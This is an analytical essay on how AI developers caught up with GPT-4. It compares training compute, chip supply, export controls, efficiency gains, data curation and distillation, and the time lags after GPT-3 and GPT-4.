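Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 using nearly twice as much training compute, while Qwen2-72B came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4 using about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. By the summer of 2024, a company did not need OpenAI's computing power to get close to GPT-4, though it probably had a year earlier. The best-documented models that fell short in 2023 all used less than half of GPT-4's compute, which alone can explain most of the performance gap between them and GPT-4.

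### GPT-4's training run

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 68 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI never published the total, so the estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware. Many of the details came out in July 2023, when SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online summary of leaked details, describes a run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which averaged 32% to 36% of their top speed.

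It is easy to check whether these figures fit together. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training, so the whole cluster could do

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP per day

Running at full speed for 90 to 100 days, GPT-4's training cluster would have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 operations. At 32% to 36% of full speed, it would have performed 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's estimate is near the middle of that range.

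The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since whoever compiled the leak may have calculated the percentage from the total. SemiAnalysis's later *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) keeps the total and the duration but changes the chip count to about 20,000 A100s, which would have had to run at 40% to 44% of top speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, so either count is plausible.

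Figures from Inflection AI provide another rough check on the estimate of GPT-4's compute. The company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. If the two Inflection models used about the same amount, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. However, Inflection may have based its 40% figure on the same leaks.

Epoch AI is more cautious than this arithmetic suggests. It labels each estimate "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning it is 90% sure the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively. Its data table labels GPT-4 "Likely", but *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative". A factor of 31 is surely too wide on the upper side, because if the leaked hardware and duration are right, the cluster could not have done more than 6.7 × 10^25 operations even at full speed.

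GPT-4 took a huge amount of computing power to train, but OpenAI had not suddenly sped up its scaling. If OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, as Cottier guessed, the computing power used in its largest training run grew about 4.4-fold a year from then until August 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth for the most notable AI models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

Google's largest published model, PaLM, used about an eighth of GPT-4's training compute. It had 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Google probably finished PaLM around November 2021. If Google had increased its training compute 4.1-fold a year from then, it would have reached GPT-4's level in about May 2023, nine months after OpenAI. Google was training Gemini that month.

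### What the rivals used

These are Epoch AI's estimates for the main rivals, in order of release. Most of the labels come from its data table, but "high-precision" and "low-precision" come from its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Likely |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 0.19 | Speculative |
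| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10^23 | 0.04 | Confident |
| Yi-34B | 6.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 | Confident |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.48 | High-precision |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | Low-precision |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Likely |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.76 | Low-precision |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 0.38 | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.05 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.14 | Confident |
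| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | Confident |

The compute figure for Claude 3 Opus is weak evidence here because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores, based on how much compute other models had needed for similar results. Using it to show that compute produces good scores would be circular, and Epoch AI warns against doing so with such estimates. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the true figure.

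The other estimates are better supported. Epoch AI calculated Llama 3.1 405B's compute from its size and training data, and Mistral Large's from the reported cost of training and the price of renting chips. For Gemini Ultra, it combined what Google had disclosed about its hardware with an estimate from test scores.

How much of a rival's shortfall came from its smaller budget? The formula that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses to study efficiency can give a rough answer. It treats a model's capability as

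C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Models of different sizes from one family share the same recipe, and therefore the same b, so comparing them gives k. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for three generations of Llama and gets an average k of 0.168 on its own scale. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Since these are the two models that Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150 on the ECI, the average converts to about 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute.

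The table below applies this to GPT-4's rivals. The predicted gap is how far each model would have trailed the March version of GPT-4 if its developer's methods had been exactly as good as OpenAI's in 2022.

| Model | Released | Gap predicted from compute | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 6.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
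| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.4 ahead | 3.1 ahead |

The near-perfect match in the first two rows is partly luck. A tenfold increase in compute adds between 6.6 and 11 points, depending on which Llama family supplies k, so the prediction for Llama 2 could be anywhere from 9 to 16. Claude 2's compute is a guess, and GPT-4's score has a wide interval. Still, these numbers give little evidence that Anthropic or Meta used worse methods in July 2023 than OpenAI had used a year before. They had trained much smaller models, and their shortfall in compute would be expected to leave them about as far behind as they were.

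The pattern changed in the spring of 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B performed nearly as well as GPT-4, although based on their compute they should have been 12 and 8 points behind. Llama 3 70B, released weeks before Qwen2 with more than twice its compute, did about as well as expected for the compute it used. So did Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that Meta matched GPT-4 mainly by using more compute.

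In June 2024, Patel and Nishball similarly argued that people who thought AI had stagnated since GPT-4 were generally right, because nobody had yet put far more compute into a single model. In their account, Google and Meta had used at least as much compute as OpenAI for Gemini Ultra and Llama 3 405B, but with an inferior design. OpenAI had used most of its additional compute on smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

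Inflection-2 is hard to explain by compute alone. By November 2023, Inflection had about half of GPT-4's compute, which by the same formula should have put its model only three points behind. Epoch AI has no score for the model, so the actual gap is unknown, but Inflection itself ranked it second to GPT-4.

A small training run does not always mean that a company was short of chips. The cluster described in the leak could have trained Llama 2 70B in three and a half days. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, and a year later it used 47 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI surveyed large models and found that most of those with published weights had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train, at most a twentieth of GPT-4's total. For Meta in early 2023, as after GPT-3, the limit may have been how much it wanted to spend on a model it was going to give away.

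### Chips, clusters and time

The largest companies could afford to train a model like GPT-4. *GPT-4 Tokens* puts the cost of GPT-4's final run at about $63 million, assuming a dollar per chip-hour. Patel and Wong called such sums trivial for firms like Google and Meta, and argued that the real constraint was getting enough chips to work together to finish a run in a reasonable time. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five others to match GPT-4 "in the near term".

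A better chip, Nvidia's H100, was already on sale. Its top speed is 989 trillion operations a second, more than three times the A100's. At 40% of that speed, which Patel and Nishball report for very large runs, about 6,500 H100s could have repeated GPT-4's training in 95 days. *GPT-4 Tokens* gives a more optimistic figure of 55 days for 8,192 H100s, which would require running them at 56% of top speed. At 40%, they would take 77 days.

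But in 2023 companies wanted far more H100 chips than they could get. The shortage was worst for start-ups such as Anthropic, Inflection and Mistral, which needed thousands of chips and mostly had to get them through cloud companies. Google was less exposed because it trained Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. This may help explain why Google could train Gemini Ultra with more than twice GPT-4's compute, while Mistral managed about half of GPT-4's.

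Developers also need a reliable network between their chips, because thousands of them have to exchange results constantly. In an example from Patel and Nishball, each chip's network link fails once every five years on average, so some link in a cluster of 16,000 chips fails about every 2.7 hours. A single failed link can take a whole server out of the run, and unless the developer has prepared for this, training restarts from the last saved copy. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, such failures were part of the reason OpenAI's chips averaged only about a third of their top speed.

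A company starting from nothing would therefore have to order chips, build a cluster, train the model, post-train it and test it before release. OpenAI spent 90 to 100 days on GPT-4's main training run and then 195 to 225 days on everything up to the release. At the same pace, a rival that began training on the day GPT-4 came out would have released its model 285 to 325 days later, so there was little slack for ordering chips and building a cluster first.

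Google took 331 days from GPT-4's release to match it, and Anthropic took 356. If they had trained and tested their models at OpenAI's pace, Google would have had at most six or seven weeks to obtain chips and prepare the training run, and Anthropic at most ten. That is very little time for a cluster of this size, especially during a shortage. More likely, both companies had secured most of their computing power before March 2023, or they made up time by testing their models for less time than OpenAI did. If they had waited for GPT-4's release before ordering any hardware, they would probably have taken well over a year to match it.

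Training accounted for a small part of Meta's delay. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would take about 70 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP required. That is 14% of the 497 days between GPT-4's release and Llama 3.1 405B's. The remaining time included acquiring the chips and post-training, but also work on two earlier generations, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so hardware does not explain the whole delay.

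Chinese companies also faced US export controls. On 7 October 2022, two months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions that exchange data more slowly, and on 17 October 2023 the government moved to restrict those as well.

The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they did not stop them from training models at close to GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in January 2024, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is slightly more than was used for Mistral Large, whose French developer was not subject to the controls.

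Scarcity may have forced Alibaba and DeepSeek to use computing power so efficiently, but companies without such restrictions were making similar progress. Google's Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from June 2024, took 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of GPT-4's total, and scored less than four points below it.

### Needing less compute

Matching GPT-4 became cheaper because developers learned to get more from each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 after t years is

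2.1 × 10^25 / g^t

The best-known estimate of g is about three. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, attributes it to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues covering 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later paper with Ho as first author, estimates g at about six. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, that gives a yearly saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9-fold.

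The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The paper gives a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. The estimate depends almost entirely on k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the last result but had no good reason to leave it out.

By June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4's release, matching it would have taken 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP if training efficiency had tripled each year, or 2.2 × 10^24 if it had grown sixfold. That month, Alibaba came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4's score with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, between those two figures.

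March 2023 is the wrong starting point, though. GPT-4's methods were at least as old as August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, so rivals had 22 months to improve on them by June 2024. Over 22 months a threefold gain brings the requirement down to 2.8 × 10^24, very close to what Alibaba used, and a sixfold gain brings it down to 7.9 × 10^23. The choice between the two starting dates matters as much here as it does for the lags themselves:

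| Model | Share of GPT-4's compute | Yearly gain, counted from March 2023 | Yearly gain, counted from August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 1/21 | 14× | 5.7× |
| Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 1/7 | 4.8× | 2.9× |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | 1/23 | 5.9× | 3.8× |

DeepSeek-V2 did not quite reach GPT-4's level, so its figures are slightly too high. Phi-4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scores 131, five points above GPT-4, so its figures are too low as a measure of what it took to match GPT-4. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text written by other models, and the figures also leave out the compute used to train and run those models. Excluding that compute, Phi-4 took about 15% more than Llama 2 70B had 17 months earlier, and it scores almost 18 points higher.

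Counting from August 2022, then, gains of three- to sixfold a year are enough to explain how the rivals that used the least compute caught up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* proposes a much faster rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It covers only how quickly the compute needed to reach a level fell after the first model reached it, and it includes gains from post-training. That rate does not fit this case, although the measure seems right for followers. If the compute needed had fallen 16-fold a year from GPT-4's release, 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about what 01.AI had used for Yi-34B, should have been enough to match GPT-4 by June 2024. No model on Epoch AI's index came near GPT-4 with so little compute by then.

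The estimate may be high partly because some of the models it starts from used compute unusually inefficiently. Llama 3.1 405B took more compute than GPT-4 to reach a similar level, so almost any efficient later model would look like a dramatic improvement. The post's forecast for the following year is lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is probably false. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a technique saves only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 75% in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If many real improvements are like that, a developer with a small compute budget gains less from them than the average rate suggests.

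Compute seems to have stopped being the main limit in the first half of 2024. In 2023 no company is known to have come close to GPT-4 with a small training run, and a larger run was the surest way to improve. By June 2024 a developer with the right methods could match GPT-4 with a seventh of its compute, or about 2,000 H100s running for six weeks at 40% of their top speed. Google and Anthropic had already worked through the period when more compute was needed, and they caught up anyway. Developers of open-weight models, who typically had less compute or chose to use less, gained the most from the lower requirement.

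Computing power still mattered more than the size of the final run suggests, because developers also need it to find better methods. Cottier had assumed that a whole project takes about three times as much compute as its final run, and a laboratory that tests many ideas may need far more. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed many recent gains in models' abilities to better algorithms and not just more compute, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He still called compute an important foundation of AI research. He added that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

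A training run the size of GPT-4's is now small for the leading companies. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the time OpenAI needed for one.

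## How far data and know-how set the pace

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, 52 times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Any large company could collect that much text from the public web, so a shortage of raw text probably did not delay GPT-4's rivals. Selecting good text and producing examples of good assistant answers was harder, partly because developers needed a fairly capable model of their own to do it. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's design seems to have been a smaller obstacle.

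### The supply of text

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 300 billion | OpenAI |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | Meta |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Meta |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 13 trillion | Leak |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | Meta |

OpenAI never published the GPT-4 figure, which comes from the leak of July 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists the sources of the text as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and RefinedWeb, a cleaned selection from Common Crawl. But RefinedWeb came out in June 2023, ten months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so whoever compiled the leak may have guessed at the sources.

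The quantity is plausible, though. Meta used small training runs to work out how much text suits a given amount of compute, and found that the best number of tokens grows roughly as compute to the power 0.53. For Llama 3.1 405B's budget, the rule gave 16.55 trillion. Scaled down to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, it gives

16.55 trillion × (2.1 / 3.8)^0.53 ≈ 12.1 trillion tokens

which is close to the leaked figure, although Meta derived the rule from its own data and for a different type of model.

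The web holds far more text than the 13 trillion tokens reported for GPT-4. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, 18 times as many, but much of that text is junk. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3%. A filter that strict would leave only about 3 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens. To reach 13 trillion, a developer would have to accept more pages, add other sources or repeat the best text. OpenAI had already repeated text for GPT-3, training it on one small collection of better web pages 2.9 times over while using less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

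Outsiders could also copy a competitor's selection of training data if they knew roughly what was in it. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, describes each source in about a paragraph. *RedPajama* (2024) used those descriptions to rebuild the dataset, which came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta had not specified which web snapshots it used or how its quality filter worked, so *RedPajama* trained its own filter and set the cut-off to leave about as much web text as Meta had. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that it had used public and licensed text.

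### Choosing the text

Developers knew before GPT-4 that they had to clean web text. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes Microsoft and Nvidia's rival to GPT-3, notes that unfiltered Common Crawl is worse than curated collections. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows how much work cleaning had become by 2024.

Meta wrote its own program to extract text from web pages without garbling mathematics or code. It removed duplicate pages, then any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The line filter removed some good text along with menus and cookie warnings, but test results improved substantially.

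To choose pages for Llama 3's training data, Meta described the quality it wanted, had Llama 2 rate a sample, and trained a much smaller model on those ratings to judge the rest with less computation. It found pages with code and mathematics in a similar way. This reliance on an earlier model may be one reason Meta needed several generations to catch up.

Meta then chose how much of each kind of data to use. It trained several small models on each candidate mix, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and tested the most promising mix on a larger model. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Code from GitHub had made up 4.5% of the mix for the first LLaMA. To test whether a small new dataset was worth including, Meta took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and finished its training on 40 billion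 tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. These experiments take computing power, so a company short of chips would also have had trouble improving its data.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* provides some evidence against filtering. In its experiments with a pool of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually learned more from the whole pool than from any of five filtered versions. But these models went over the same small pool many times, and filtering left them with even less to learn from. GPT-4's rivals, by contrast, could find more text on the web than they had the computing power to process once, so it made sense for them to choose the best.

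A lack of books is unlikely to explain why Claude 2 fell short of GPT-4. Books are harder to get legally than web pages, so OpenAI's licensed text could have given it an advantage, but Anthropic had millions of pirated books before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 of them in early 2021, as Publishers Weekly reports from the ruling in a lawsuit by authors. According to the ruling, *Order on Fair Use*, he took at least five million more copies from the pirate library LibGen that June, and Anthropic took another two million from a second library in July 2022.

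Meta tried to license books but gave up when this proved harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. The authors who sued Meta argued that it had downloaded LibGen in October 2022, at first only to see whether the books made good training data, according to the ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). In one internal test, adding books improved Llama's results on a set of yes-or-no questions by 4.5% to 6%, dev.ua reports. The gain is useful but too small and too narrow to account for GPT-4's lead.

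### More text or better text?

Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. Comparing Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the same size, 70 billion parameters, is one way to separate these causes. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on over 15 trillion tokens, about eight times as many as Llama 2 70B, and it scores 9.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index. But training on more text also takes more compute, and Llama 3 70B used 9.8 times as much. At about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute, that alone should have added 8.9 points.

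After accounting for compute, very little is left for better data to explain. The remainder is 3 points with the lowest estimate of what compute adds, and below zero with the highest. Better data probably contributed something, because Meta trained Llama 3 70B for much longer than is efficient for its size, and compute used that way improves performance less than usual.

The amount of training text seems to have depended on compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 47 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Under Meta's rule for matching text to compute, that increase required 7.7 times as much text, and Meta used 8.7 times as much. In 2023 Meta had about the right amount of text for its training run, and more text would have been of limited use without more chips.

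Alibaba's Qwen2-72B is better evidence that quality mattered. Judging from its size and Epoch AI's compute estimate, it was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, less than half as many as Llama 3 70B, yet it scores three points higher. Both are dense models of almost the same size. The most likely explanations are better text and better post-training, although Alibaba may also have tuned its model for well-known tests.

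The case that data was a bottleneck is therefore weak for raw text, which cost little both for GPT-4's rivals and for the labs that followed GPT-3. The case is stronger for selected text, but public evidence is not enough to determine how much stronger. Measuring the effect of selection would require training the same model once on OpenAI's text and once on a rival's, and OpenAI has not released its dataset.

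### Human feedback and synthetic examples

Post-training needs data that developers can't simply download. For Llama 3.1, Meta had people converse with its models, compare two answers at each turn and rate how much better the preferred one was. They could also edit the preferred answer to improve it. Meta trained a separate reward model on these choices to score answers automatically. For each prompt, Meta then generated typically 10 to 30 answers, kept the highest-scoring one and trained the main model on it. Finally, it trained the main model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

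Meta repeated this process six times, collecting new comparisons each time. Each round depended on models from the one before, so Meta could not run them all at once, however many people it hired. The method was not secret, since Meta had already used it for Llama 2, but a company that started later had completed fewer rounds.

OpenAI could also learn from ChatGPT's users from November 2022. Patel and Wong counted its lead in real-world usage among its most durable advantages. Usage data would help most with the kind of quality that Arena's voters notice. It explains much less of GPT-4's lead on exams, because OpenAI found that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training.

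Models can write some of the training examples themselves. Meta generated over 2.7 million for programming alone. For about a million of them, Llama 3 wrote a problem, a solution and tests, and Meta ran the code. If the code failed, the model got the error message and tried again. Meta kept only the examples that passed every check. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

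Meta had to check the answers of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, before training the model on them. Without the checks, the training did not help and sometimes made the model worse. But the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when Meta trained them on a larger model's answers.

By 2025 developers were also using models to produce text for the main training run. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had a model rephrase web pages of fairly good quality in five ways, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens, more than Meta had used to train Llama 2.

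### Learning from GPT-4's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Meta's results suggest that it would have helped companies trailing OpenAI more than OpenAI itself, which had no better model to learn from. Rivals could not distill GPT-4 until they had access to it, which in practice meant March 2023. They could then train their models on its answers or use it to grade them.

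Some researchers began training models on GPT-4's output almost at once. In April 2023, a Microsoft team published 52,000 examples written by GPT-4 and used them to fine-tune a small LLaMA model. Microsoft later said GPT-4 was the main teacher model for the Phi models that preceded Phi-4. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and none of these models was among the first to match GPT-4.

There is much less evidence that the models that did reach GPT-4-level performance were trained on GPT-4's answers. Meta describes using its own models to write and check synthetic examples for Llama 3.1. No statement like Microsoft's is public for Gemini Ultra or Claude 3 Opus. A company that trained on GPT-4's answers would have had good reason not to say so, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using those answers to develop competing models.

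Rivals may also have trained on some of GPT-4's answers by accident. Anthropic's training text for Opus ran to August 2023 and Meta's for Llama 3.1 to the end of that year. People had posted plenty of GPT-4's writing online by then. Cloutier and colleagues argue that distillation helps followers uncover a leader's advances, but they do not estimate how much time it saved GPT-4's rivals.

### What OpenAI kept secret

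Ilya Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that he worried rivals would quickly replicate GPT-4. Patel and Wong agreed that it was replicable and thought OpenAI hid the design for this reason.

The main secret was reportedly that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts. Where a dense model uses all its parameters on every token, a mixture of experts has several alternative blocks of them, called experts, and a small network that chooses which blocks to use. According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and uses two experts at a time. Processing 13 trillion tokens with two experts takes

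6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, as expected, since it leaves out the parameters that every token uses. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed 1.4 × 10^26. The leaked figures are at least consistent with each other.

The mixture-of-experts design was not a well-kept secret. The Decoder pointed out that the idea was nearly 30 years old and that Google had already used it in a language model called Switch Transformer. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, SemiAnalysis predicted in *The AI Brick Wall* that GPT-4 would move beyond dense models. Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, in December 2023.

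Rivals could also match GPT-4 without OpenAI's design. Meta chose a dense model for Llama 3.1 405B because it was more stable to train, though this may have required more compute. Qwen2-72B is also dense.

Experience with large training runs was harder to get from a leak. Meta learned a lot from its own runs. Its engineers had to restart OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times. Llama 3.1 405B's training used about 16 times as many chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Only three needed significant manual work, because Meta had automated the handling of the rest. The training was also much more stable than OPT's.

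People can take such experience with them when they change jobs. Former Meta researchers helped found Mistral in 2023, and within a year the company had a model about five points below GPT-4. Meta had to finish Llama 2 without them, so these moves can also slow down the company that loses the researchers.

Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, but they left OpenAI well before it trained GPT-4. Two of the best-known researchers to follow them, Jan Leike and John Schulman, joined Anthropic in May and August 2024, after the release of Claude 3 Opus. Less prominent hires from OpenAI may have shared useful details earlier, but such exchanges rarely become public.

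Access to a leader's knowledge does not guarantee a quick copy either. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that Microsoft had failed to use its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property effectively. But Microsoft is an imperfect test, because it could already sell GPT-4 and had little reason to build a similar model.

Rivals also learned from the release that a model as good as GPT-4 was possible. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Okemwa's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, called this kind of knowledge "a huge cheat code". His colleague Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could by then rebuild GPT-4. But both spoke after OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5, and the small team would have had all the tools and methods from that project, while a rival in March 2023 had only the proof that such a model was possible.

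That proof probably mattered less than the one GPT-3 had provided, when Google still had to be persuaded that larger language models were worth building. Google was already training Gemini two months after GPT-4's release, so it must have begun preparing earlier. GPT-4 may have led Google and Anthropic to spend more or move faster, but only their internal plans from before and after March 2023 could show by how much.

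## The lags after GPT-3, GPT-4 and later models compared

Rivals took about 18 months to match GPT-3 and 12 to match GPT-4, measured from one public debut to the next. The best-known figures show a longer lag after GPT-4 (12 months) than after GPT-3 (seven), but they measure different things. Open-weight developers also caught up faster with GPT-4, in 16 months instead of 23 or more. The lags after later models were shorter still, although most leading models stayed ahead of open-weight ones for longer than the usual average of three or four months.

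### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same clocks

The seven-month lag runs from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training, a date Rethink Priorities took from a fact sheet in the appendix of DeepMind's paper. The 12-month lag after GPT-4 runs to the public release of Claude 3 Opus.

In the table below, Gopher and Opus count as the first closed rivals. "Debut" means the date of the GPT-3 paper, of GPT-4's release, or of the developer's first public presentation of a rival model.

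| Clock | After GPT-3 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debut to end of closed rival's training | 7 months | 5–12 months |
| Debut to closed rival's debut | 18 months | 12 months |
| Debut to closed rival's opening to the public | Never happened | 12 months |
| Debut to first open-weight match | 23 months if OPT-175B counts, otherwise at least 26 | 16 months |
| End of training to closed rival's debut | About 26 months | 18–19 months |
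| End of training to first open-weight match | About 31 months if OPT-175B counts, otherwise at least 34 | 23–24 months |
| Training to training, closed rival | About 14 months | 11–19 months |
| Training to training, open-weight rival | About 27 months if OPT-175B counts, otherwise unknown | 16–24 months |

The GPT-3 figures in the last four rows are approximate because they depend on Cottier's guess that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019.

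The first row has the figure to compare with the well-known seven months. Anthropic finished training Opus between five and 12 months after GPT-4's release, so by this measure it may have been faster or slower than DeepMind. In the second row, the lag after GPT-4 is clearly shorter. No row shows that rivals took longer to match GPT-4 than GPT-3.

Much of the difference in the second row comes from how long DeepMind kept quiet. The formula for the lag from release works for GPT-3 too, if publication takes the place of release. In months,

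14 + (12 − 7) = 19

where 14 is the training-to-training lag, 12 is the time DeepMind held Gopher back and 7 is the time OpenAI held GPT-3 back. The result is a month above the actual 18 because some of the dates are known only to the month. If DeepMind had published as quickly as OpenAI did, Gopher's debut would have come about 14 months after GPT-3's. That is only two months longer than customers waited for Opus.

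The training-to-training row does not settle whether the technical gap shrank, since DeepMind's 14 months are inside Anthropic's range of 11 to 19.

### A different first rival

Gopher is a debatable choice as GPT-3's first rival. DeepMind finished training it well before anyone else had a comparable model, but several companies announced theirs before the Gopher paper appeared. Other choices give these lags, in months:

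| Rival to GPT-3 | Debut to debut | Training to training | Cottier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | 12 | 19 | Even odds of being as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 15 | 20 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | 17 | 21 | Likely as good, in Chinese |
| Gopher | 18 | 14 | Better |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Up to 19 | 21 | Better |
| PaLM | 23 | 25 | Much better |

The lag after GPT-4 also depends on which event marks its end. Google announced Gemini Ultra nearly nine months after GPT-4's release and opened it to subscribers after 11 months. GPT-3's rivals mostly debuted in papers and press releases, so Ultra's announcement is arguably more comparable to their debuts than Opus's release is.

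With any of these pairings, a closed rival appeared at least as soon after GPT-4 as after GPT-3. The closest case is HyperCLOVA against Opus, at 12 months each, but the evidence for HyperCLOVA is a press release and a judgement that could have gone either way. Jurassic-1-Jumbo is a more convincing case, and outsiders could buy it, as they could Opus. It came 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders only began using GPT-3 some time in the seven weeks after the paper, so customers waited 13 to 15 months for an alternative, which is fairly similar to the 12 months for GPT-4.

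The evidence that GPT-3's rivals matched it is also weaker than the evidence for Opus. A stricter test would probably have ruled out some of the early rivals and made the lag after GPT-3 longer.

The lag did not grow, which is a little surprising given how much less OpenAI published about GPT-4. In late 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about language models, and he thought this would slow their competitors. He was right about OpenAI's secrecy. It is harder to say whether it slowed anyone, because GPT-4's rivals had advantages that GPT-3's rivals had lacked: more money, faster chips and a firm belief that large language models were worth building.

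### The first open-weight matches

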